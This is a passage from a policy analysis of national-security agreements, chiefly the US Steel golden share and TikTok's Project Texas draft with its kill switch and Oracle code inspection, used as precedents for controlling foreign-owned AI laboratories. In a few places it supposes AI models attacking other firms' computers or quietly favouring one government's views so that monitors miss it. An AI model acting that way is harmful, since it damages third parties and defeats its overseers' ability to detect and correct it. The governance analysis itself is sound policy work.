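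The charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is President, he or someone he designates must give the consent. Under any other president, the monitoring agencies, the Treasury and the Department of Commerce, must give it. The White House said the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", according to the Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025), but the charter's wording contradicts this. Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (November 2025) named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, as his designee and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both are government employees, unlike the proxy holders at DRS.

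Former officials disagree about how unusual the US Steel terms are. Stephen Heifetz, who once worked at CFIUS, told S&P Global that the President's direct involvement was unique but might change little, because the monitoring agencies answer to the President anyway. Plotinsky thought that many of the aims were familiar from other agreements. Keeping facilities in the country and having a government-approved director are familiar terms. But a promise to keep supplying the government is much narrower than US Steel's ban on idling plants, which lasts two years at Granite City and ten years elsewhere and applies whoever buys the steel. The trade specialist Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, says that the American armed forces need little domestic steel and get none from US Steel. If he is right, a government concerned mainly with jobs can invoke national security to make a company agree to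 keep operating. It could do the same with an AI laboratory that employed many people or offered popular products.

### The phone call about Granite City

The ban on idling mattered within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then telephoned US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow the stoppage and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Paoli (2025), *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*. On 19 September the company reversed its decision.

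The White House said it had blocked the closure "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The Associated Press's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that US Steel declined to discuss that account. The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company replied that it was complying fully. US Steel gave way before any formal veto, so nobody had to decide whether its plan counted as temporary idling. The episode is good evidence that a veto of this kind can stop a closure, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if the owner resisted.

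Granite City also depends on the rest of the company. It idled its last working blast furnace in 2023 and has since processed steel slabs made elsewhere. When US Steel changed course, it promised to keep supplying slabs "indefinitely". Without them, the plant would have had nothing to process, even if a ban on idling had kept it open. An AI unit that needs its parent's servers or software updates has the same weakness, so a continuity duty would have to cover both the unit and those supplies. At US Steel, the vetoes over investment and sourcing give Washington some of this protection.

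The agreement binds the companies but not their workers. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (Portside, 2026) reports that the agreement was complicating US Steel's contract talks with the union in September 2026. A strike could shut a plant that both the owner and the government wanted open. A few engineers could similarly stop work at an AI laboratory by resigning.

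### If Tokyo ordered a stop

If the Japanese government ordered Nippon Steel to idle Granite City while Washington wanted the plant to keep running, Japanese law could require Nippon Steel to comply, but the company has also promised Washington to keep the plant open. US Steel is a Delaware corporation, so American law and its own charter would require it to refuse.

Nippon Steel would have a better chance of carrying out the order to idle the plant than Leonardo would at DRS. Leonardo gave up its votes, but Nippon Steel has kept the power that comes with owning the whole company. The government's one director could warn Washington about a planned closure but could not outvote the rest of the board. The charter protects the plant by making the decision to idle it void.

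A void decision can still stop production. If managers sent the workers home and shut down the machines, a later ruling that they lacked authority would not restore the lost output. To get production restarted, the US government would need a court order, or would have to pressure the company by threatening a fine of up to the value of the purchase and perhaps a forced sale. Those threats would probably work, since the plants and most of the managers are in the United States. Nippon Steel could then face punishment in Japan for disobeying a Japanese halt order.

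The golden share would be much less useful if Washington wanted production to stop and Tokyo wanted it to continue. The President can refuse to let US Steel close a plant, but the vetoes do not let him order a closure. Trump's June 2025 order reserved the authority to issue "further orders" about the companies, but it rests on section 721, and a court might not accept that a power over transactions extends to shutting down a production line. The government would probably have to rely on its ordinary authority over businesses on its own territory.

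A host state could hold the same kind of veto over an AI unit. If Britain had a golden share in the American-owned laboratory near London that let it veto idling the site, the laboratory could not lawfully obey Washington's halt order without a British minister's consent. If the minister refused, the American parent would have to defy its own government or break its promise to Britain.

The exception for temporary idling would then matter more than it does at a steelworks. If a clause let the laboratory pause a model for 72 hours on safety grounds, the laboratory could at first obey a halt order from Washington while the two governments talked. Without such an exception, even an hour's pause could breach the agreement.

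## Project Texas: the terms of TikTok's draft agreement

TikTok's draft national security agreement is much more detailed about cutting off a service than about keeping it running, whereas the US Steel terms are mainly about keeping plants open. The draft is dated 23 August 2022 and appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, a collection of documents for TikTok's challenge to a 2024 law that would ban the app unless its parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Nobody signed the draft, and it still has blanks for the date and the names of the monitoring agencies. The government decided its terms were not enough. In September 2025, President Trump approved a plan for a joint venture in which ByteDance would hold less than 20% of the stock, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

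The dispute began when ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app, in November 2017. CFIUS did not review the purchase at the time, and ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States the following year. CFIUS sent ByteDance questions in 2019, and told it in July 2020 that no safeguards would resolve the committee's concerns. Two weeks later President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up everything that supported TikTok's American operations. ByteDance sued, but the two sides paused the case to negotiate. The agreement would have resolved both the order and the lawsuit.

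ByteDance's home state is harder to identify than Leonardo's. ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the US government says its headquarters are in China, and the company acknowledges significant operations there. China's power over ByteDance therefore comes largely from the operations and people on its territory, including engineers who help write TikTok's code.

### The subsidiary and its directors

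Under the draft, ByteDance keeps much of its control over the American business. TikTok Inc., the Californian company that provides the app to about 170 million Americans a month, remains in charge of strategy, new features and budgets. Below it, ByteDance must set up a ring-fenced subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security within 180 days of signing. This unit runs the American platform (the servers and software behind the app), looks after American users' data, and does any moderation or advertising work that requires access to that data.

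Three directors govern the subsidiary. Each must live in the United States, hold only American citizenship, be eligible for a security clearance, and never have worked for ByteDance. The companies nominate the directors, and the monitoring agencies have 21 days to object. The three directors also form a security committee with sole authority over the subsidiary's data security, cybersecurity and national security matters. The chair of the subsidiary's board also sits on TikTok Inc.'s board, which needs that person's vote for any decision that directly affects compliance.

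The three directors owe duties only to the subsidiary and the monitoring agencies. They must act first in the US national security interest, "as determined by" the agencies, and then in the subsidiary's interest. Leonardo DRS's proxy holders have similar priorities, but they judge the national interest for themselves. If the agencies determined that national security required a pause, TikTok's security directors would find it hard to refuse, although no clause gives the agencies a general power to order one.

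Ama Adams, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Forbes that the inspection rights and the outside monitor were somewhat typical of such agreements (Ropes & Gray, 2023). But she said of the structure's allegiance to the United States, "I've never seen language, per se, to that extent". Given the precedent at DRS, it was more unusual to let the agencies decide what American interests were.

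ByteDance could not dismiss this board on its own, the way the owners did in the $8.5 million CFIUS case. To remove a security director, the companies must give 20 days' notice, nominate a replacement and get the agencies' written consent. The agencies can have a director removed within two days if they determine that the person has seriously failed in the role or undermined the agreement.

The owner keeps a long list of vetoes. The subsidiary needs its shareholder's consent to merge, dissolve, file for bankruptcy, start a major new line of business or borrow more than 5% of its annual operating budget. It also needs consent for "any material changes to the scope" of its existing products and services. ByteDance could argue that a long shutdown was such a change. The directors could reply that the security committee alone decides national security matters. The draft does not clearly settle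 who would be right.

The agencies can also influence who works for the subsidiary. They can reject its senior managers, who must be US citizens living in the United States. They can block the transfer of any ByteDance employee who is not a resident US citizen. The subsidiary needs the agencies' written consent to hire anyone who has worked for ByteDance in the past year. Anyone who leaves the subsidiary must generally wait a year before returning to ByteDance, which makes it harder for the parent to reward loyalty with a future job.

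The rules on everyday contact are looser than those at DRS, where a proxy holder must approve business visits in advance. TikTok's subsidiary and ByteDance may communicate freely as long as they log their electronic messages. ByteDance could therefore ask the subsidiary's engineers to switch something off, but the request would leave a record, and the engineers report only to the subsidiary's own managers.

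### Oracle, the monitors and the cost

The American software company Oracle has the most practical power under the draft, as the "trusted technology provider". The subsidiary must run the American platform in Oracle's cloud, on machines in the United States, except for some servers that deliver videos quickly to users. ByteDance may not own any part of Oracle. The companies need the agencies' written consent to dismiss Oracle, but the agencies can require them to replace it.

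Several other outsiders watch the subsidiary, ByteDance and Oracle:

- A third-party monitor attends the subsidiary's board meetings without a vote and receives reports of violations.
- A source code inspector looks for security weaknesses and reports directly to the agencies. The companies must put the inspector's fees into escrow every year, so they cannot threaten to withhold payment over an unwelcome finding.
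- A third-party auditor checks matters such as whether moderators follow TikTok's published policies, and a separate auditor examines cybersecurity.
- A council of at least three outside experts gives advice on content moderation but has no operational role.

The draft agreement requires ByteDance to transfer American users' data to Oracle and then destroy its own copies within 120 days. Auditors check the company's American systems, and another outside firm verifies the deletion worldwide. ByteDance must then certify every year that it has no copies. These rules exempt public videos and certain technical and sales data. A government that wanted an AI unit to hold the only copy of a model's weights would need similar checks and would have the same difficulty proving that no other copy remained.

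TikTok began to carry out the plan without a signed agreement. It created the subsidiary and, by its own account, moved the American platform to Oracle's cloud. Project Texas reportedly cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run, or roughly $4 to $6 a year for each American user. The draft makes ByteDance responsible for funding the subsidiary, and the companies for paying Oracle, so the parent pays for its own supervision. A business with a small local market might prefer to leave rather than pay such costs.

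### How an update reaches American users

Suppose that ByteDance's engineers write an update with two parts. One changes how the app on a user's phone records video, and the other changes how the platform chooses which videos to recommend. Under section 9 of the draft, in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix, the update goes through these steps:

1. ByteDance puts the new source code in a secure inspection facility, the Dedicated Transparency Center, where Oracle can see every change as it happens. At least one site is on Oracle's own premises.
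2. ByteDance supplies an inventory of the software's components and where each came from. Oracle checks the inventory against the code.
3. Oracle's engineers examine the code, by hand and with automated tools, for security flaws and malicious code. If Oracle believes it has found malicious code, it tells the agencies and the third-party monitor before it tells ByteDance.
4. The subsidiary and Oracle compile the code, which means turning it into software that a machine can run. Nobody else may do this, and software for the platform must be compiled in Oracle's cloud.
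5. Oracle adds its digital signature to the inventory. The companies may not deploy software on the platform without that signature.

Oracle must finish inspecting the video-recording change before American users can download the new version of the app, but it can finish inspecting the recommendation change up to 30 days after the software goes live. The signature covers the inventory of components, so it does not guarantee that Oracle has finished inspecting the code. A harmful change to the recommendations could therefore affect users for a month before anyone outside ByteDance understood it.

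The first inspection of all the existing code could take much longer. Oracle has 180 days to complete it after the subsidiary opens, which could be 180 days after signing. Meanwhile, ByteDance may keep updating the code unless Oracle decides the updates would delay the inspection.

ByteDance must fix any problem to the satisfaction of both Oracle and the subsidiary. If the two disagree about whether the code is secure, the security committee decides. Oracle can then appeal to the monitoring agencies, whose decision is final. ByteDance has no vote at any stage. Oracle alone decides when an inspection is complete, and if it lacks the time or money to do the work, ByteDance has 15 days to fix the shortfall.

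The draft is more lenient about what the recommendation system promotes. Oracle tests whether the software follows its documentation and TikTok's published policies. The results users see cannot be the only evidence of a violation, because the draft accepts that machine learning can produce varied content without a breach. If ByteDance does not correct a violation, this part of the draft lets the agencies publish the finding but not take the system offline.

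### The temporary stop

Section 21.3 requires the companies to temporarily block access to the American platform, and to make sure that Oracle does too, within three days of any of 12 events. The press called this a kill switch, but the monitoring agencies cannot use it whenever they like.

| Event that requires a stop | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|
| The companies fail to set up the subsidiary, with the required staff and assets, on time | None |
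| The subsidiary does not join the agreement on time | None |
| The companies fail to sign an approved contract with Oracle on time | The agencies responded late because of a US government shutdown, or Oracle alone caused the delay |
| The companies fail to sign an approved contract with a replacement for Oracle on time | The same, with the replacement in Oracle's place |
| The subsidiary or Oracle reports that ByteDance has not provided enough money | ByteDance must first have a chance to pay, and the agencies can decide that no stop is warranted |
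| Oracle reports that it cannot get access to the source code, or that ByteDance has interfered with an inspection | The agencies can decide that no stop is warranted |
| Oracle reports the release of software that has not gone through the required inspection or signature | None |
| Oracle reports that the app still lacks agreed security protections 120 days after the subsidiary's opening deadline | None |
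| Oracle, an audit or other monitoring indicates that ByteDance kept American users' data, or access to it, deliberately or through gross negligence | None |
| Oracle reports that the companies are not storing or protecting the data as required | The agencies can decide that no stop is warranted |
| The companies fail to remove a person or firm from a role after the agencies tell them to | None |
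| The companies lack a legal approval, including any required by the Chinese government, and so cannot meet their obligations | None |

Once one of these events happens, the companies must carry out a temporary stop without waiting for an order. The clause lets the agencies excuse three of the events, and another section lets them waive any part of the agreement, though with a presumption against doing so. If the companies do not fully carry out a stop, section 21.5 lets the agencies tell Oracle to suspend access. That instruction is close to a halt order, and it goes to an American company that controls the machines.

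A report from Oracle can set off six of the 12 events. That gives a private company unusual influence over whether 170 million people can use an app. Oracle also earns money from hosting the platform, so it would have a reason not to report a borderline case. The source code inspector and the auditors partly guard against this because they report separately.

Despite its name, the stop has no time limit. It lasts until the agencies consent in writing to restore access, which they do only when they find, "in their sole discretion", that the companies have dealt with the cause. A minor breach could keep TikTok offline for months if the agencies were not satisfied.

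The stop can also be slow to start. The three days are calendar days, but if the last one falls on a weekend or a federal holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. If an event happened on the Wednesday before a holiday Monday, the stop would not be required until the following Tuesday. That delay may be acceptable for a data breach, but an AI model that was breaking into other firms' computers could do a lot of damage in six days.

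The 12 events are all failures to build or respect the ring fence. They do not include a sudden threat to national security or a foreign propaganda campaign on the app. The agencies could not add a new event by themselves, because every party must sign an amendment. They could ask to renegotiate if they thought the terms had become inadequate, but a company could reject a proposed change, and that refusal alone would not prove bad faith.

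The stop also covers only users' access to the American platform. ByteDance can continue to serve people elsewhere, and the clause does not require anyone to switch off the servers or delete the software. A clause with the same wording, applied to an AI laboratory, would cut off its customers but let its own staff keep using the model.

### Oracle's own power to suspend the service

Section 9.15 of the draft provides another route to a shutdown. ByteDance keeps the exclusive right to alter its source code, but the agencies, the subsidiary, the third-party monitor and Oracle can each request a change they consider necessary for compliance. ByteDance has three days to respond with a plan.

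If ByteDance refuses, fails to respond or does not follow its plan, Oracle must look for another way to secure compliance. If there is none, Oracle gives notice that it will suspend all or part of the platform in two to four days. ByteDance can avoid the suspension by fixing the problem to Oracle's satisfaction or by getting a waiver from the agencies. Two of the three security directors can also prevent the suspension by certifying, with detailed reasons, that it is unnecessary.

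This power is more flexible than the temporary stop, but slower. Oracle can suspend only the affected part of the platform, and it must restore access as soon as ByteDance supplies an acceptable change. But ByteDance first has time to respond, and Oracle has to consider alternatives. A government could use the same design for an AI model that needs correcting but is not dangerous enough to shut down at once.

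### The clauses on conflicting law

Section 22.6 of the draft places the agreement under US federal law, and section 22.8 requires lawsuits about it to be filed in the federal courts in Washington, DC. Both are ordinary terms for a contract with the American government. They would prevent ByteDance from asking a Chinese court to interpret its promises, but they would not prevent a Chinese regulator, which is not a party to the agreement, from taking ByteDance to court in China.

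Section 22.9 preserves any other powers the United States has, including any over what the companies and their agents do "within or outside the United States", but it creates no new jurisdiction abroad. ByteDance therefore could not claim that the agreement lists everything the US government may demand. If the government later found a law that allowed it to shut down the platform for a reason not among the 12 events, the agreement would not prevent it from doing so.

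Section 22.10 requires the companies to notify the agencies immediately if any law that applies to them is inconsistent with the agreement, and to "resolve the conflict to the satisfaction of the CMAs" (the monitoring agencies). The clause has no exception for Chinese law or any other country's law.

This wording binds the companies, but China is not a party to the agreement, and a contract cannot change Chinese law. ByteDance could seek an exemption from the Chinese government, move the affected staff or data to a country where the law does not apply, or ask the American agencies for a waiver. If none of this worked, it would have to break either Chinese law or the agreement. Under Section 22.10, ByteDance bears the consequences of an unresolved conflict, since the United States could penalise it for failing to do something that only Beijing could allow.

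The draft also makes it harder for ByteDance to excuse a breach by citing another government's orders, as Dresser did. Under section 22.2, each company waives, as far as the law permits, any defence that the agreement or an obligation in it is illegal or unenforceable. An American court would have to decide whether this covers an obligation that is illegal only in China, but the wording is broad enough for the US government to argue that it does.

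Other sections are less strict. Oracle has to monitor traffic between the American platform and the systems that serve users elsewhere, which could conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. If it does, the subsidiary must explain the conflict to the agencies within 14 days and work with Oracle on ways to minimise it "to the greatest extent possible". A similar rule applies when Americans abroad ask TikTok to treat them as American users. The negotiators evidently recognised that some conflicts would persist, and in these two cases they did not require a complete solution.

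The agreement would also depend on the American government staying open. In many places, the agencies' silence counts as approval after a set number of days. Section 22.17 pauses those periods during a shutdown caused by a lapse in funding. If a 90-day shutdown began the day after TikTok nominated a new security director, the 21-day review would take almost four months. The section does not pause the companies' own deadlines, so they would still have three days to carry out a temporary stop, and few officials might then be at work to approve ending it.

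### If Beijing stopped the flow of code

Suppose China required a permit to send TikTok's source code to Oracle and refused to issue one, while the US government wanted the app to stay available. ByteDance could not both obey Chinese law and keep its promise to supply the code. Its engineers in China could be punished there for obeying the agreement. The subsidiary and Oracle would be under American law, and the existing software would be running on American machines.

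The subsidiary and Oracle could physically keep TikTok running for some time, because the subsidiary would have a licence to the technology and Oracle would have the latest code in its inspection facility. But they would have no right to alter ByteDance's code, so they could not lawfully repair a serious security flaw in it. An AI unit that held a copy of its parent's model weights might similarly be able to run the current model but depend on the parent for corrections.

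The temporary stop would make the problem worse. A missing Chinese approval that kept the companies from meeting their obligations is one of the 12 events that would require them to cut off American users within three days. Beijing could in effect shut down the American platform by refusing a permit, unless the monitoring agencies granted a waiver. The negotiators probably included this event to discourage ByteDance from using Chinese law as an excuse.

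Nothing in the draft agreement offsets this by requiring that the platform keep running. The closest provision, section 8.4, requires that the subsidiary "continues to maintain and operate" the platform exclusively in Oracle's cloud. Read in context, it concerns where the platform runs and does not forbid closing it. ByteDance's obligation to fund the subsidiary does not guarantee continued operation either, because the specific remedy if ByteDance stopped paying would be another temporary stop.

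Washington would be in a much stronger position if it wanted TikTok offline and Beijing wanted it kept running. Once one of the 12 events had occurred, the agencies could act through Oracle to take the app offline, and ByteDance could do little from China to keep the American servers available. But ByteDance would still have its own copy of the code and servers in other countries. The draft partly addresses this problem by requiring the companies to stop American users, as far as reasonably possible, from changing their location settings to reach a foreign version of the app. That requirement depends on ByteDance's cooperation, which would be least reliable if Beijing had ordered it to keep serving Americans.

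## Why Washington rejected Project Texas, and what replaced it

American officials rejected the draft agreement because too much of it depended on ByteDance's cooperation. They studied it for about six months after TikTok submitted it in August 2022. On 6 March 2023 they told the company that the terms were inadequate. They said the only workable solution they could see was for ByteDance to sell the American business to a trusted buyer and for the source code and algorithm development to move out of China.

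ByteDance did not sell TikTok, so Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The Act would prohibit American app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok or keeping it running from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. TikTok challenged the Act under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, arguing that the government could have accepted the draft agreement instead. In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit examined that argument at length and rejected it.

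Much of the evidence about the draft came from two witnesses. David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained the government's objections. Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS before co-founding a cybersecurity company. Their declarations are in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix. The government blacked out the classified parts of Newman's declaration, and Simkins had to reply without seeing them.

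### Whether anyone could have checked

Newman argued that nobody outside ByteDance could see what the Chinese government asked it to do. Several Chinese laws require companies to help the security services and forbid them to reveal it. The draft's monitors would have had no access to ByteDance's conversations with officials in Beijing.

Inspecting the source code would not have filled that gap, because TikTok employees can promote a video by hand, using a feature called "heating", and users cannot tell. The company uses heating for ordinary commercial reasons, but an employee could also use it to spread a video that Beijing wanted Americans to see. Newman gave the example of a foreign adversary invading an American ally. Videos criticising the alliance would look the same on screen whether they spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or because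 China had asked for them.

The amount of code was another problem. ByteDance told the government in 2022 that TikTok had 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as Windows. Oracle estimated that reading it all would take three years even if ByteDance changed nothing, but the draft allowed 180 days for the first inspection. The government had few people of its own to help. Kevin Vorndran, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said in another declaration that the bureau had no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring CFIUS agreements.

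Simkins replied that the officials had described the threat from China without taking account of the draft's controls. The recommendation system would run in Oracle's cloud, the subsidiary would control its training there, and ByteDance would have no technical means of feeding it data. Oracle would inspect the code for hidden ways of tampering with the system, which is easier than explaining every recommendation. The government and Oracle would also receive the "playbook" for decisions people make by hand, and a council of outside experts would review it. He thought China would find it easier to influence other social networks than a TikTok operating under these rules.

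These answers address interference by engineers in Beijing better than they address heating. An employee in Los Angeles could promote a video at ByteDance's request, record a plausible business reason, and formally comply with the playbook, so the monitors would have to judge the employee's motive.

### The data that would still leave

The government also objected that the draft let some information about American users reach ByteDance. The company could receive certain business and engineering data, and could see protected personal data in special situations such as lawsuits, suicide attempts and terrorist emergencies. Newman said monitors might see data leaving the United States but could not tell a legitimate transfer from one that served Chinese intelligence. He also doubted that removing people's names would protect them, citing a study that found 15 demographic facts were enough to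 identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

Simkins said that Newman had misread the draft. Anonymised data counted as protected data, so ByteDance could not have it. Usernames and phone numbers could leave only after the subsidiary had hashed them, which means running them through a mathematical function that is extremely hard to reverse, even for a government. Even in an emergency, ByteDance could not collect protected data itself. The subsidiary would have to release it, under rules the American government had approved beforehand.

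Newman's declaration does not discuss hashing, and Simkins seems to have had the stronger argument on these details. But TikTok's witnesses conceded that ByteDance would still get some protected data. To show that a sale was impractical, they also argued that TikTok could not compete with global rivals if its American business stopped sharing data with the rest of the company. The judges used this argument as evidence that the government's concern was real.

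### Whether the subsidiary would have resisted its parent

Much of the draft relied on the American subsidiary to refuse ByteDance's demands. The government predicted that the subsidiary's staff "would not resist demands to comply", even if they knew the pressure came from Beijing.

Newman pointed to how the subsidiary had behaved since TikTok set it up in May 2022. Later that year, according to Forbes, ByteDance dismissed four internal auditors for tracking journalists by their IP addresses. People who knew TikTok's operations told investigators that employees had sent one another large amounts of American users' data over Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which ran on servers in China. TikTok started a project in 2022 to find and remove this data. Yet ByteDance's negotiators said the subsidiary's employees would keep using some ByteDance products, including Lark, after the agreement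 took effect. Newman understood that audits of the subsidiary were still taking place in China in 2024.

Newman acknowledged that none of this broke the agreement, which nobody had signed. Simkins thought past conduct was irrelevant. He accepted for the sake of argument that the threat was high, and asked only whether China could exploit TikTok if the companies carried out every term. That is a reasonable way to test an agreement's design, but it assumes the companies would carry out the terms even when nobody could check, which is what the officials doubted most.

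Newman compared TikTok with the foreign-owned defence contractors that DCSA supervises. He said the Defense Department makes FOCI agreements only with companies it believes are seeking profit and so will behave well to keep their classified contracts. Leonardo DRS therefore has a strong reason to obey its proxy agreement, but TikTok had no classified contracts to lose. If Beijing told ByteDance to put national objectives ahead of profit, a fine might not deter the company.

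He also contrasted TikTok with simpler CFIUS cases. If a Chinese company bought a business next to a military base, CFIUS could require fences, a guard at the gate and a ban on Chinese visitors, then check the logbooks and camera footage. TikTok had no similar boundary to police, because harmful and harmless uses of the app involved the same data and software. An AI laboratory would fall between these cases. Inspectors can check who enters a server room, but would find it much harder to check whether a parent company's update had subtly changed what a model does.

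The D.C. Circuit accepted that the draft would have reduced the risk to some extent. It did not decide which witness was right about the rest, and treated those disputes as questions of judgement on which judges should defer to the President and Congress. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The court noted that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. The ruling is therefore good evidence of why the government refused to trust a ring-fenced unit, but weaker evidence that the unit would have failed.

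### The argument over the temporary stop

TikTok's lawyers relied heavily on the temporary stop, which they called a kill switch. The government could use it if TikTok released uninspected code or broke the rules on protected data. One of TikTok's witnesses called it a "unilateral remedy" of a size unmatched in other CFIUS agreements.

Newman said that the clause would not give the government "anything resembling complete discretion to shut down the TikTok platform". Most of the 12 events that would require a stop were obvious failures to carry out the agreement, such as not paying Oracle. A conclusion by the intelligence agencies that TikTok had become dangerous would not allow officials to order a stop, nor would officials' own distrust of the algorithm. He added that the process had several steps, each of which ByteDance could contest in court or in talks with officials.

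Both descriptions can be true, because TikTok was describing how severe the remedy was and the government was describing how free it was to use that remedy. Closing the app would have been a far heavier penalty than T-Mobile's record CFIUS fine, but the monitoring agencies had wide discretion only over when to end a stop.

Newman overstated his case in places. He said the clause did not allow a stop over whether the Chinese government could reach Americans' data, but it required a stop if ByteDance had kept that data, or access to it, deliberately or through gross negligence. That would cover one of the most likely ways for China to get the data. The clause would not have applied to data the agreement allowed ByteDance to have. As for lawsuits, ByteDance could have asked a judge to block a stop, but so can almost any company that receives a halt order in the United States.

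Newman's objection about timing is harder to answer. The government could use the stop against a serious threat only if it learned of the threat early enough to act, and he thought that too unlikely for the clause to deter anyone. Even with complete discretion, officials would have needed to know that something was wrong. When an AI model breaks into other firms' computers, the victims may report it, but a model that quietly favours one government's views may leave no victims to alert officials.

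The court agreed that the stop was too narrow to settle the government's concerns. But it also thought the draft might violate the First Amendment by involving American officials in the daily running of a platform where people speak to one another. The judges compared it to *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. They said a sale would avoid the problem because it would end Chinese control without putting American officials in charge of what people saw.

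This would have made the clause hard to fix. Letting officials order a stop whenever they liked would have resolved Newman's complaint, but it would also have strengthened TikTok users' argument that the government was controlling their speech. The same problem could arise with a popular chatbot. American courts might more readily accept a power to halt a model that is attacking computers than a power to halt any model officials consider a threat.

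### What the Supreme Court decided, and the night TikTok went dark

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, on narrower grounds than the D.C. Circuit appeals court. The appeals court had assumed that the Act must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the government to choose the least restrictive measure that works. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test without that requirement. It held that the aim of keeping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was enough to justify the law, and did not rely on the danger of covert propaganda.

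Under this approach, TikTok could not win by showing that its draft agreement was a milder alternative, because Congress was entitled to prefer a sale even if supervision might have achieved much of the same result. The justices therefore did not need to decide whether Oracle could have inspected the code or whether the temporary stop would have been adequate.

TikTok shut off its service for American users on the evening of 18 January, a few hours before the Act took effect. It restored the service the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He signed an order to do so on 20 January and extended the delay several times while his administration looked for buyers.

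The Act came closest to a working halt order of anything in the TikTok dispute, and it did not depend on a promise from ByteDance. It put its duties on American companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user. China could tell ByteDance to keep serving Americans, but it had no comparable hold over the companies that supplied the app stores and servers. The United States could make those companies act without inspecting any source code. Much still depended on the President, since the app came back while the law was in force.

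### The joint venture of January 2026

ByteDance handed control of the American app to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, in January 2026. Its managing investors are Oracle, Silver Lake (a private equity firm) and MGX (an investment firm), according to Net Influencer. TikTok announced that each would hold 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and other investors, some of whom also own shares in ByteDance, hold the rest.

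ByteDance kept its stake just under 20%, which matters because the 2024 Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from that country hold at least 20% of it.

The venture has seven directors, most of them American. One is Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business. The 2022 draft's rules on directors would have kept him off the American subsidiary's board. The sale changed the owners more than the managers. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its chief security officer, Will Farrell, both gave declarations for TikTok in the court case.

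Oracle is still responsible for security, and it stores American users' data and the recommendation algorithm in its cloud. It is now also a part-owner, so a shutdown would reduce the value of its shares as well as its hosting income.

TikTok says that the venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Retraining lets Americans influence which videos the system learns to promote, but it starts from software ByteDance's engineers developed. Other companies in ByteDance's group still run advertising, online shopping and the connections with the global app. Levine (2026) reports in *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* that ByteDance "controls the most valuable parts of its business".

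These arrangements raise a problem under the 2024 Act, which requires more than a change of owner. The President must also find that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese-controlled affiliates, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm. President Trump determined in September 2025 that the plan qualified. The best argument for his view is that the venture, with Oracle's supervision, decides how the algorithm works in the United States. The argument against it is that the venture still relies on ByteDance for the algorithm and much of its commercial business.

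### China's permission for the algorithm

China could influence the sale because the algorithm was under its export controls. On 28 August 2020, two weeks after President Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell, the Chinese government added technology for recommending personalised content to its list of restricted exports. Even if an American law required a sale, ByteDance now needed a permit from Beijing to export the algorithm that made the business valuable.

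This had already come up in court, where an American intelligence official said that Chinese law would not allow TikTok to export its source code. Simkins answered, in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix, that a refusal by Beijing would be a serious breach of the agreement and would let the American government suspend the app. He offered this as reassurance, but suspension would not have helped a government that wanted to keep the app online.

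Beijing eventually approved the deal, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025). Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, had said in September 2025 that the plan included a licence to use the algorithm. ByteDance has disclosed few details of the joint venture, so outsiders cannot tell whether the licence covers future versions or whether each would need a new permit.

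The licence lets China make the argument the Reagan administration made about Dresser's compressors, that a government keeps its power over technology a company has only licensed. American courts would probably reject this argument, but Chinese courts could enforce it against ByteDance, whose engineers and founders have ties to China that an American sale can't remove.

### "Owned" and "developed"

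The American government soon began to treat the change of owner as resolving its security concerns about TikTok. A 2022 law had banned the app from federal devices, and in 2023 the White House budget office had issued instructions for carrying out the ban. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded in a written opinion that the law no longer covered TikTok. The budget office withdrew its instructions on 11 August, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reports that the White House said the move to American investors meant TikTok was no longer a national security threat.

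Mike Masnick, a critic of both the ban and the sale, thinks the Justice Department ignored the plain words of the law. He points out in Techdirt's *Bytedance stories* that the law names TikTok and also covers any successor "developed or provided by ByteDance Limited or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". ByteDance still owns part of the venture, and Americans are using the same app as before.

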